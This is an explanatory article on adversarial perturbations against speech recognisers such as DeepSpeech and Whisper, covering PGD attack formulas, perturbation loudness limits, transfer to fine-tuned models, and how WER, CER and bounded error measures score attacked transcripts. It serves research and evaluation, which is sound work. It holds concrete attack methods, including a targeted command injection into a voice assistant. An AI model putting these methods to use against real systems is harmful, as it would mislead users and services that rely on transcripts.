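# Adversarial attacks on automatic speech recognition and the choice of transcription error measures

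## What is an adversarial attack on a speech recogniser?

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Dictation programs, live captions, voice assistants and meeting-transcription services depend on it. An adversarial attack on a recogniser adds a faint signal, called a perturbation, to a recording. The perturbation is computed so that the recogniser produces the wrong text while a person still hears the original words.

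The best-known demonstration is Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), which attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, then a leading recogniser. Their web page of the same name has two clips. DeepSpeech transcribes one as "without the dataset the article is useless". It transcribes the other, which is the same clip plus a perturbation, as "okay google browse to evil dot com". A careful listener can just tell the clips apart, but hears the sentence about the dataset in both. Much larger models have since replaced DeepSpeech, and the same basic method still works on them.

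### From waveform to frames

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, usually 16,000 for each second of speech. DeepSpeech takes them as 16-bit integers, up to about 32,768 in either direction, while most newer work rescales them to lie between −1 and 1. A single sample carries almost no information about what someone said, so a recogniser usually begins by cutting the waveform into short frames and measuring each frame's energy at different frequencies. DeepSpeech works with 50 frames a second. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, an OpenAI model that many later attacks target. Whisper measures energy in 80 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds.

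All of these steps are differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change to any audio sample would affect any score computed from the network's output. Attacks with access to the model rely on this.

Recognisers differ more in how they turn frames into text. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) sorts current systems into three families: models trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), encoder-decoder models, and systems that feed encoded speech into a large language model. Systems in the third family also produce the transcript piece by piece, as encoder-decoder models do, so what follows about encoder-decoder models largely applies to them too.

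### CTC and its loss

CTC makes it possible to train a recogniser on recordings and their texts without knowing which letter belongs to which frame. For every frame, a CTC network gives a probability for each character and for one extra symbol, the blank (written "–" below). Choosing one symbol per frame gives an alignment, and a fixed rule collapses the alignment into text by first merging repeats and then dropping blanks. For example, the six-frame alignment a a b – – b becomes a b – b after merging and "abb" after the blank is dropped. Without the blank between them, the two b's would have merged into one. Hannun (2017) notes in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* that the blank separates "hello" from "helo" in the same way.

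Many alignments collapse to the same text. The probability of a text $y$ given the audio $x$ is the sum over all of them, and the probability of each alignment is the product of its frame probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(y)} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\pi_t \mid x)$$

Here $\Pi(y)$ is the set of alignments that collapse to $y$, and $T$ is the number of frames. The CTC loss, $-\log P(y \mid x)$, is near zero when the network gives the text $y$ a probability close to 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

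For example, suppose there are two frames, and in each the network assigns a probability of 0.4 to "a" and 0.6 to the blank (–). Three alignments collapse to the text "a": a a (0.16), a – (0.24) and – a (0.24). Their probabilities sum to 0.64, which gives a loss of about 0.45 in natural logarithms. The empty text has only one alignment, – –, with probability 0.36 and a loss of about 1.02.

Real recordings have too many alignments to list: about $10^{40}$ for 100 frames and a text of 50 characters. Dynamic programming computes the sum with little computation by keeping one running total for partial alignments that have produced the same output by the same frame. Since the sum consists of additions and multiplications, the loss stays differentiable.

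### Encoder-decoder models

Given the audio, CTC treats the symbol in each frame as independent of the symbols in other frames. In Hannun's example, a speaker says "triple A", and both "triple A" and "AAA" are reasonable transcripts. If a transcript starts with "A", it should continue with "AA" rather than "riple A", but CTC alone cannot express that preference.

Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder turns the whole spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, and its decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the probability of token $y_i$ as $P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$, where $y_{<i}$ are the tokens already written, $h$ is the encoded speech and $c$ is a short prompt of control tokens that set, for instance, the language and the task. Each step is a classification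 over a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. The decoder stops when it produces an end marker.

The matching loss is cross-entropy, which *SQ-Whisper* (2024) writes as the sum of the negative log probabilities of the tokens. If the three tokens of a text get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02. Both trainers and attackers normally compute the loss of a given text by feeding the decoder that text's earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones. This is called "teacher forcing".

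### Decoding

Both kinds of network output probabilities, and a separate search turns these into one transcript. There are too many possible texts to check them all. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol at each frame (for CTC) or token at each step (for an encoder-decoder model) and never revises a choice. It is fast but can miss the most probable transcript. In the two-frame example above, it chooses the blank both times and so produces an empty transcript, although "a" is nearly twice as probable.

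Beam search keeps several partial transcripts, extends each, and discards all but the best few. Radford and colleagues kept five for long recordings, mainly because greedy decoding got stuck more often in loops of repeated text. This reduced the average error over seven test sets modestly, from 11.0% to 10.6%. The choice of decoder also affects attacks. When Carlini and Wagner tuned perturbations to greedy decoding, a beam-search decoder often produced something close to the chosen sentence but not identical to it.

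### The attack as an optimisation

Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (2018), described an attack as a variation on training. The attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the recording until a wrong text becomes probable, whereas training keeps the recordings fixed and adjusts the model until the right text becomes probable.

Write $x$ for the recording, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $y$ for the correct text and $L$ for the model's loss. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong transcript, usually as wrong as possible, and so looks for the perturbation that raises the loss of the correct text the most:

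$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

A targeted attack aims at one text $y^{*}$ of the attacker's choosing and lowers the loss of that text:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y^{*})$$

In both cases $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. Targeted attacks often also include the perturbation's energy in the quantity they minimise, as in the formula in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), so that the search keeps making the perturbation fainter within the limit.

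Untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones because the resulting transcript can be gibberish. Carlini and Wagner considered them mostly uninteresting for speech because an attacker gains little from turning "test sentence" into "test sentense". That view is reasonable for attacks that stop at the first error, but much of the recent work is on attacks that continue until almost every word is wrong, and it does not fit these.

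### The gradient-sign step and its repetition

How does one find $\delta$? The simplest method comes from work on images, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which for audio means one number $g_i$ per sample, positive if raising that sample would raise the loss and negative if lowering it would. Then move every sample by the same small amount in the direction that helps:

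$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

For small changes, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. If no sample may move by more than $\varepsilon$, this sum is at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, and the sign step reaches that maximum. If all 16,000 samples in a second of audio have gradients of equal size, the sign step makes all 16,000 contributions add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, leaving a total on the order of $\sqrt{16{,}000}$, or about 126, times a single contribution. A perturbation no larger than faint hiss can therefore raise the loss by an amount that random hiss of the same strength almost never would.

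The approximation fails once the samples have moved some way, because the gradient changes. The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that this beats the single step. The repeated form is projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack today:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(x+\delta, y))\big)$$

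Each round takes a step of size $\alpha$ and then projects $\delta$, which means moving any sample outside the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ to the nearest end of that range. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with $y^{*}$ and changes the plus sign to a minus.

In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) start the attack from random values within the limit and take 100 steps of $\varepsilon/40$, which is enough for a sample to cross the whole permitted range. After each step they also clip the waveform to between −1 and 1. The loss is CTC for wav2vec 2.0, a widely used CTC recogniser, and teacher-forced cross-entropy for Whisper. They ran the attack on 1,000 recordings of read English and used random noise under the same limit as a control. The figures below are word error rates, roughly the share of words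 that the recogniser got wrong. On clean recordings, Whisper scored 5.3% and wav2vec 2.0 scored 3.9%, both in their "base" size.

| Limit $\varepsilon$ | Whisper, noise | Whisper, PGD | wav2vec 2.0, noise | wav2vec 2.0, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 38.5% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | 5.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 95.5% | 5.2% | 34.1% |

The values in the noise columns hardly change, so the damage comes from the shape of the perturbation, not its size. CTC models can also be vulnerable, despite the results in the right-hand column. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger variant of PGD to raise the word error rate of a large multilingual wav2vec 2.0 on Polish from 18.8% to 102% (the rate can pass 100% when the transcript has extra words).

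The perturbation's shape also has to line up with the speech. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) made a perturbation with the same kind of update, but their loss measured how far the internal representations of several speech models moved from those of the clean recording. The perturbation raised the word error rate of HuBERT, another speech model, to 193%. The same perturbation shifted in time gave 14%, and random noise of equal energy gave about 10%.

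### How faint is faint?

Papers state the size limit in three main ways, and the numbers are easy to confuse.

The limit in the table above is on the largest change to any sample, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. On a scale from −1 to 1, a limit of 0.001 lets each sample change by up to a thousandth of full amplitude, or about 33 units in a 16-bit file. This limit suits the sign step, but it doesn't depend on how loud the speech is, so the same $\varepsilon$ is less noticeable under a shout than under a whisper. Prescott and colleagues partly correct for this by scaling every recording to the same peak before the attack.

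Carlini and Wagner measure the loudness of the perturbation relative to the speech, in decibels. They calculate the peak level of each signal, $\mathrm{dB}(x) = \max_i 20\log_{10}|x_i|$, and subtract the speech's level from the perturbation's, so the result is negative when the perturbation is quieter. Their mean of −31 dB means that the perturbation's peak amplitude is about one thirty-fifth of the speech's. They compare this difference to the one between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

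Most recent papers quote the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares whole signals instead of peaks. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, define it as

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

where $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. Higher means a quieter perturbation. At 20 dB the logarithm is 1, so the norm of the speech is 10 times that of the perturbation. Energy goes with the square of the norm, and the perturbation therefore has a hundredth of the energy of the speech. At 40 dB it has a ten-thousandth.

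An SNR limit can be turned into a limit on each sample. Nafez and colleagues require an SNR of at least 27 dB and enforce this by keeping every sample of the perturbation below the speech's root-mean-square level divided by $10^{27/20}$, or about 22, so the limit is lower for quieter recordings. The sample limit is stricter than the SNR limit, since a perturbation could satisfy 27 dB overall and still contain a few large spikes. Peak-based decibels cannot be converted to SNR by a fixed formula, because one loud click changes a recording's peak a great deal but its total energy very little.

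None of these numbers measures what a person hears. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, prefer SNR to a limit on sample values because the ear responds to energy, and because loud speech can mask a numerically large disturbance. But SNR is an average over the stretch it covers, so it doesn't show whether the added energy falls under a loud vowel or in a pause. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty wherever the perturbation rises above the level that the speech would mask at that moment and frequency. Prescott and colleagues also report PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality that gives clean recordings 4.64. Under the attack on Whisper, the score is 4.12 at the smallest limit shown and 1.59 at the largest. The 95.5% in the table therefore comes from badly degraded audio, which makes the 38.5% the more informative result.

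### What the attacker has to work with

PGD as described needs gradients, so it is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. A perturbation transfers when it is built on one model and succeeds against another. A universal perturbation is one fixed signal meant to work on any recording.

Many organisations take a public model such as Whisper, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. This secrecy offers less protection than it seems to, because an attack built on the public model can transfer to the private one. Nafez and colleagues built perturbations on the public models without querying the further-trained versions. Across four models and three languages, these perturbations raised the average word error rate of the further-trained versions from 16.4% to 92.6%.

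Universal perturbations are designed for cases where the attacker may not know in advance what someone will say. The optimisation is the same except that it averages the loss over a set of training recordings, so the resulting signal cannot exploit the weak points of any particular one. Olivier and Raj fitted a single 30-second perturbation to 70 sentences to make Whisper misidentify the language as Serbian. At an SNR of about 40 dB, it raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 points on recordings it had not been fitted to. Liu and colleagues instead play a sound of about a second before the speaker starts, so it does not need to be aligned with the words.

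## How is the error in a transcript measured?

An attack often corrupts only some of the words in a transcript, so judging it requires a score that can measure partial error. Nearly all such scores are based on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. The two sequences are the reference, which is the text treated as correct, and the hypothesis, which is the transcript being tested. In an attack test, the same formulas apply whether the reference is the speaker's words, the recogniser's transcript of the clean recording or the attacker's chosen sentence.

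The example throughout is a person who says "turn off the kitchen light" and a recogniser that writes "turn on the kitchen lights".

### Edit distance

Vladimir Levenshtein introduced this distance in 1965 for error-correcting codes, and it often goes by his name. Dynamic programming finds it without trying every possible series of edits. Write $r_1 \dots r_N$ for the symbols of the reference, $h_1 \dots h_M$ for those of the hypothesis, and $d(i,j)$ for the distance between the first $i$ symbols of one and the first $j$ of the other. Then

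$$d(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} d(i-1,\,j) + 1 & \text{(deletion)} \\ d(i,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{(insertion)} \\ d(i-1,\,j-1) + [r_i \ne h_j] & \text{(match or substitution)} \end{cases}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two symbols differ and 0 if they agree. A deletion is a reference symbol missing from the hypothesis, and an insertion is an extra symbol in the hypothesis. The starting values are $d(i,0) = i$ and $d(0,j) = j$, because reducing a text to an empty one takes one deletion per symbol, and building a text from an empty one takes one insertion per symbol.

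For "off" and "on", letter by letter, the table comes out as follows.

| | (nothing) | o | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **o** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **f** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **f** | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The last cell holds the smallest of three sums. Coming from above gives 1 + 1, from the left 2 + 1, and along the diagonal 1 + 1 because "f" and "n" differ. The minimum is 2, which is the distance between the words. The number of cells grows with the product of the two lengths, but a sentence is short enough to compute easily.

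### Word and character error rate

The word error rate (WER) counts edits in whole words and divides by the length of the reference:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. The example has two substitutions in five words, so its WER is 40%. The character error rate (CER) is the same ratio counted in characters. Turning "off" into "on" takes two edits and adding the "s" takes one, so the CER is 3/26, or 11.5%. The 26 characters include four spaces, and Hugging Face's *Audio Course documentation* also counts spaces in its worked example. Without the spaces, the CER would be 3/22, or 13.6%.

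Word error rate (WER) and character error rate (CER) can each obscure how serious an error is. *Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2023) compares the transcripts "wood" and "mode" for the reference "word". Both have a WER of 100%, but the CER is 25% for "wood" and 75% for "mode". CER thus shows how badly a word was mistranscribed. In the kitchen example, however, it makes a reversed command look like a minor error, since "off" and "on" differ by only two edits. WER gives the nearly harmless error "lights" the same weight as "on". Measures that compare meaning are designed to distinguish such errors.

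Reporting both WER and CER gives some idea of how an attack damages a transcript. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that deletes faint frequency components from a recording instead of adding a perturbation. On a corpus of read English, the finer-grained version of the attack raised DeepSpeech's WER from 21.7% to 59.7% and its CER from 10.7% to 38.6%. CER rose by a larger factor, which suggests that the attack made more words wrong and also garbled more of each wrong word.

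People's judgements also seem to follow the CER more closely than the WER. Thennal, Gopinath and colleagues (2024), in *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation*, asked 20 people per language to rate four recognisers' transcripts of 50 recordings. In English, the ranking by CER had a correlation of 0.75 with the human ranking, compared with 0.70 for WER. The gap was similar in Malayalam and Arabic. This modest gap comes from ordinary recognition mistakes and may not hold for the stranger transcripts that attacks produce.

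### Ties between alignments

More than one set of edits can often achieve the edit distance between two transcripts. Fisher and Fiscus, in *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, align "the best of times" with "the test times". Either "test" replaces "best" and "of" is deleted, or "test" replaces "of" and "best" is deleted. Even the mix of edit types can vary. For example, "word" becomes "mode" through three letter substitutions, or through one substitution, one deletion and one insertion. A finding that an attack "mostly causes deletions" therefore depends partly on how the scoring program chooses between equally short sets of edits.

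Fisher and Fiscus, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed choosing the alignment in which paired words sound most alike. They showed 13 speech experts both kinds of alignment for 25 sentences, and the experts preferred the sound-based one in 292 of 325 judgements.

WER also depends on how the alignment weights each type of edit. According to the manual for sclite, NIST's scoring program, the default weights are 4 for a substitution and 3 for an insertion or deletion. Suppose the transcript of the kitchen command is "kitchen light is now on". Replacing all five words takes five edits and gives a WER of 100%. Deleting "turn off the", keeping "kitchen light" and inserting "is now on" takes six edits. With NIST's weights, the first alignment totals 20 and the second 18, so sclite uses the second, which gives a WER of 120%. The difference rarely matters for good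 transcripts, but it can after an attack, when few words may still be in place. Morris, Maier and Green (2004), in *From WER and RIL to MER and WIL*, argue that equal weights are optimal, and the rest of this section assumes them.

### Why the rate can exceed 100%

A reference of $N$ words allows at most $N$ deletions and substitutions combined, but any number of insertions. If the recogniser writes the kitchen command correctly and then repeats it twice, the ten extra words give a WER of 200%. A text of $N$ words can always be turned into one of $M$ words with at most $\max(N, M)$ edits, so a WER above 100% requires a transcript longer than its reference. Zhang and colleagues measured a WER of 193% on HuBERT, so at least some transcripts had nearly twice as many words as were spoken, or more.

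Edit distance is symmetric, but the error rate is not, because it divides that distance by the reference length. If the recogniser reduces the kitchen command to "off", four deletions from a five-word reference give 80%. If the speaker says only "off" and the recogniser writes the whole command, four insertions against a one-word reference give 400%.

An empty transcript always scores 100%, because every reference word counts as deleted, so it can look better than a poor transcript. In *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes*, Moore and Li (2026) tested HuBERT on the Kham dialect. Before further training on that dialect, its WER was 119.5% when a dictionary-based program marked the words. Afterwards it produced empty transcripts and scored 100%. The CER, which describes the change better, rose from 54.3% to 100%.

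Some evaluations have special rules for transcripts that are empty or far too long. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of speech that mixes African languages with others, puts a placeholder in any empty transcript so that the scoring software counts it as entirely wrong instead of skipping it. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) caps the error rate for each recording at 100%. A cap keeps a few overlong transcripts from dominating an average, but it also gives a completely wrong sentence the same score as one followed by a page of invented text.

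von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, want a measure for ranking systems to be "unfoolable", with no obvious way to improve the score without improving the system. For attacks the same requirement runs in the other direction, and an uncapped WER does not meet it well. A perturbation that makes the recogniser repeat a correct sentence 20 times scores far higher than one that replaces every word.

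### Pooled and averaged rates

A test set has many sentences, and there are two common ways to get one figure from them. With $e_i$ edits in sentence $i$ and $N_i$ words in its reference, Moore and Li distinguish

$$E_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i N_i}, \qquad E_{\text{averaged}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{e_i}{N_i}$$

They call these micro- and macro-averages. The first gives every word equal weight and the second every sentence. Consider two attacks on a test set that consists of the kitchen command and the one-word command "stop":

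| | Kitchen command (5 words) | "stop" (1 word) | Pooled WER | Averaged WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 edits | 1 edit | 3/6 = 50% | (40% + 100%)/2 = 70% |
| Attack B | 4 edits | 0 edits | 4/6 = 67% | (80% + 0%)/2 = 40% |

Attack B is stronger when the error rate is pooled, meaning total errors are divided by total reference words, but attack A is stronger when the rates of individual sentences are averaged. Short sentences cause most of this disagreement, because a few inserted words can raise their individual rates to several hundred percent. Pooling reduces this effect but lets long recordings dominate the result.

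Comparisons over several test sets also average the error rates across those sets. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by the unweighted mean of their WERs on each dataset, so in its list for short English recordings, three hours of TED talks count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings. In March 2026 the best system on that list averaged 5.4%, and Whisper large-v3 averaged 7.4%.

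### Casing, punctuation and numbers

Suppose the recogniser gets every word right but writes "Turn off the kitchen light." with a capital and a full stop. A literal comparison counts "Turn" and "light." as errors because they differ from "turn" and "light". This gives a WER of 40%, the same as for the transcript that reversed the command. Evaluators therefore normalise both texts, or rewrite them in one standard form, before comparing them.

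Whisper's published code has become the usual tool for normalizing transcripts. The basic version deletes anything in brackets, replaces punctuation and symbols with spaces, and changes capitals to lower case (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026, *The Hidden Cost of Digits*). A separate English version also expands contractions, converts British spellings to American and writes numbers as digits. Other languages get only the basic version.

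Normalisation can itself create errors. The English version turns "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" but "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25", and the WER between these two correct transcripts is 67%. It also removes the commas from "One hundred, two, one, one" before converting the numbers to digits, so the reference becomes the single word "10211". A correct transcript in digits then has a WER of 400%.

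Writing numbers as digits also changes the denominator of the WER. "Nineteen eighty-four" counts as three words and "1984" as one. If a sentence has ten words with the year spelled out and one error elsewhere, its WER is 10%. With the year in digits, the same sentence has eight words and a WER of 12.5%.

These effects are large enough to change rankings. On recordings of the Polish parliament, Kacprzak and Fraś measured Whisper's WER at 15.3% against references with spelled-out numbers, and at 13.3% after converting the numbers in both the references and the transcripts. On English speeches, they compared ordinary Whisper with a version prompted to spell out its numbers. The prompted version had a slightly lower WER without number normalisation (8.4% against 8.5%), but ordinary Whisper had the lower WER with it (7.9% against 8.4%).

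The choice of software matters even more across languages. Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenWER*, scored the same transcripts in 52 languages with three tools. The mean WER was 43.4% with the normaliser from JiWER, a popular scoring library, 39.6% with Whisper's and 35.7% with their own. Their normaliser also accepts compound words written with or without a space, which lowered the rate by up to 20 points in some languages. The drawback is that it treats "setup" and "set up" as the same.

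NIST's program offers another remedy by letting a reference list alternatives. If a speaker mumbles something between "what are" and "what're", either can count as correct, and a barely audible word can be marked optional.

Two percentage points of formatting error hardly matter when an attack raises the WER from 5% to 95%, but they do matter when a very faint perturbation may raise it by only a few points. An attack could also change the format of a transcript without changing its words, for instance from "twelve" to "12", and with poor normalisation that change would count as a word error.

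### Languages written without spaces

Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words. If a program splits text only at spaces, it treats a whole Chinese sentence as one word, and any error gives a WER of 100%. Thennal and colleagues compare a Chinese sentence in simplified characters with the same sentence in traditional ones. The WER is 100%, while the CER is 37.5% because three of the eight characters differ. CER is the usual measure for such languages, and Whisper's normaliser produces it indirectly by putting a space between all characters, so that each counts as a word.

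A CER of 10% means different things in different scripts. A Chinese character usually stands for a syllable with its own meaning, so one wrong character is closer to a wrong word than to a misspelling. In some scripts, even the number of characters depends on the software, which may store a letter and its accent as one symbol or two.

The alternative is to let a program mark the words, but the WER then depends on the program. Tibetan marks the ends of syllables but not of words. Moore and Li report that a human expert placed a word boundary at 41% of the gaps between syllables in a sample of transcripts, while a dictionary-based program placed one at 87%. With that program's words as the unit, Whisper Small had a lower WER than wav2vec 2.0 on a corpus of the Amdo dialect (29.5% against 35.3%), but it had a higher CER (14.4% against 10.5%). A comparison of how well two models withstand an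 attack could also depend on the unit.

### Measures that cannot exceed 100%

Morris (2003), in *An Information Theoretic Measure of Sequence Recognition Performance*, objects to the WER because it has no upper bound and does not treat insertions and deletions alike. He accepts that neither problem matters much at low error rates. He was concerned with speech in heavy noise, where error rates are high, and strong attacks produce rates in the same range.

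Two measures avoid both problems. With $H$ for the number of correct words (hits), the match error rate (MER) is the share of aligned pairs that are errors, where a deleted or inserted word counts as a pair with nothing:

$$\mathrm{MER} = \frac{S + D + I}{H + S + D + I}$$

Word information lost (WIL) is

$$\mathrm{WIL} = 1 - \frac{H^2}{(H+S+D)(H+S+I)} = 1 - \frac{H}{N}\cdot\frac{H}{M}$$

$H/N$ is the share of the reference that the recogniser recovered, and $H/M$ is the share of its transcript that is correct. Morris derived the product of these two shares from information theory. He started with a table of how often the recogniser transcribed one word as another, with "deleted" and "inserted" as additional entries, and asked how much information the output gives about what the speaker said. If errors are spread evenly over a large vocabulary, most of that information comes from the hits,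 and the result reduces to the product. WIL is a rough approximation because recognisers confuse words that sound alike, so real errors are not spread evenly.

For the kitchen command, the measures compare as follows.

| Transcript | WER | MER | WIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn on the kitchen lights | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| off | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| (empty) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| the correct command, written twice | 100% | 50% | 50% |
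| ten unrelated words | 200% | 100% | 100% |

Only the bounded measures separate the repeated command from the empty transcript, but they give the empty transcript the same score as ten unrelated words. Von Neumann and colleagues object that the MER's ceiling of 100% limits how many errors it can register, and that symmetry is not always desirable. Kuhn and Zimmermann add that for today's recognisers both alternatives give scores close to the WER, which helps explain why few people switched. That reason applies to clean speech, but for attacked speech the scores can differ by a factor of two or more, as the last two rows show.

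### Sentence error rate

The sentence error rate is the share of sentences with at least one error. It suits uses that need an exact transcript, such as a command or a password, and it counts a sentence with one wrong letter the same as gibberish.

The sentence error rate, the share of sentences with at least one error, is usually much higher than the WER. In a sample report for NIST's toolkit, which Debian (2015) distributes, the WER is 12.0%, but 38 of the 51 sentences (74.5%) contain an error. The sentences average about 28 words. If each word independently had a 12% chance of being wrong, about 97% of sentences of that length would contain an error, so the errors in this report must have clustered in some sentences.

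## How does attacking a transcriber differ from attacking a classifier with one label?

The sentence error rate treats the whole transcript as a single label that is either right or wrong, as if the recogniser were a classifier. Much of the theory of adversarial attacks comes from work on classifiers, mostly of images, which choose one label from a short fixed list.

Such a classifier is a special case of a transcriber. Suppose the reference is always one word, $r$, and the recogniser always writes exactly one word, $h$. The shortest alignment is then either a match or one substitution, so

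$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} = \frac{[r \ne h] + 0 + 0}{1} = [r \ne h]$$

When the reference and the output are each one word, the word error rate is a right-or-wrong loss. Its mean over a test set is the classifier's error rate, whether one pools the words or averages over sentences. The match error rate, word information lost and the sentence error rate all give the same number. When the output can be longer than one word, these measures can give different numbers, and the attacker's problem changes too.

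### The number of possible outputs

DeepSpeech labels 50 frames of audio a second, giving each one of 28 symbols (26 letters, the space and the blank). Three seconds of audio therefore has $28^{150}$ possible labellings, or about $10^{217}$. Many of these collapse to the same text, but every labelling without blanks or repeated neighbours produces a different text, and there are $27 \times 26^{149}$ of those, or about $10^{212}$. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) count English words instead and get about $10^{26}$ possible sequences of five words.

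A speech recogniser has so many possible outputs that untargeted attacks are easier and targeted ones harder. On a classifier with ten labels, a perturbation that produced a random wrong label would hit any given target one time in nine. On a recogniser, almost every possible output is wrong, but a random one would practically never match a chosen sentence. Targeted attacks therefore take longer. Olivier and Raj needed 200 steps and about two minutes per recording for an untargeted attack on the medium-sized Whisper. The targeted attack took up to 2,000 steps and about 25 minutes, and on the multilingual version it still failed for 6 of 17 recordings.

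### Many decisions instead of one

To change a classifier's answer, an attacker has to raise the score of one wrong label above that of the right one. A CTC recogniser makes this kind of choice at every frame, and an encoder-decoder model makes it at every token. If a perturbation gives each of 150 frames the attacker's chosen symbol with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, all 150 come out as planned only 22% of the time. If the attacker wants any error at all, and each frame has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, at least one frame goes wrong 78% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real frames are not independent and a wrong frame can disappear when the alignment collapses into text.

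In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues trained five copies of a small network to write the spoken digits one to nine as sequences of characters. They built targeted perturbations on each copy and tested them on the other four, which wrote the target word in 42% of cases. This rate rose to 99% when they changed the last layer so that the network chose one label for the whole clip, and fell to 4% when they kept the character output but used recordings of four digits in a row.

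We would expect a fall of about that size from the number of digits alone. If each digit transfers 42% of the time, independently of the others, all four transfer $0.42^4$ of the time, or about 3%. A long target may therefore be hard to hit mainly because every word in it has to be right, even if the recogniser is no more robust on each word.

Vocabulary size and layer type affected transfer, as well as the form of the output. Raising the vocabulary from 9 words to 30 cut transfer to 19%, and replacing the recurrent layer with a convolutional one raised it to 88%. Abdullah and colleagues had started with DeepSpeech, where transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed. The networks in this experiment were tiny, so it cannot show how much each factor matters in a full-sized system.

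In an encoder-decoder model, each output token depends on the tokens before it as well as on the audio. When Olivier and Raj tried to make Whisper output a chosen sentence, they found the first token especially hard to change and doubled its weight in the loss. They do not explain the difficulty, but a likely reason is teacher forcing, which feeds the decoder the earlier tokens of the target sentence. Given "OK Google, browse", the decoder is already more likely to predict "to", so the audio needs to change less than it does for the first token, which has no earlier words before it.

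Targeted attacks on speech also need many steps. On images, a single gradient-sign step is often enough. On DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner found that moving in that one direction lowered the target phrase's loss quickly at first, but the loss then levelled off well short of what the attack needed. They attribute this to the nonlinearity of the audio features and of the recurrent network. The single step did cause untargeted errors, which can require only a small rise in the loss of the correct text.

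### Errors of different sizes

A transcriber can be wrong by a single letter, whereas a classifier with one label is completely wrong whenever it errs, as when it mistakes "stop" for "go". In Carlini and Wagner's example, transcribing "test sentence" as "test sentense" gives a WER of 50% and a CER of 1/13, or about 8%, though any reader can still tell what the speaker said.

Definitions carried over from classification don't account for this difference. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an untargeted attack as one that produces any result other than the correct text, so "test sentense" counts as much as gibberish. Recognisers also make mistakes without an attack. In the NIST sample report, about three quarters of the sentences contained an error, and by this definition each would count as a successful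 attack with no perturbation.

An error as small as "sentense" is worth little to an attacker, but untargeted attacks can do far more damage. Zhang and colleagues print what Whisper Large wrote for one recording of "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home" under several kinds of noise:

- Random noise changed "roaming" to "blooming", a WER of 10%.
- A perturbation from an existing method changed "she" to "he", also 10%.
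- Another existing method gave "roman did not listen to the wrong that hour she wanted to go home", which is 90%.
- Their own attack gave an unrelated text that ends with "have fun watching people?" three times, which they score at 250%.

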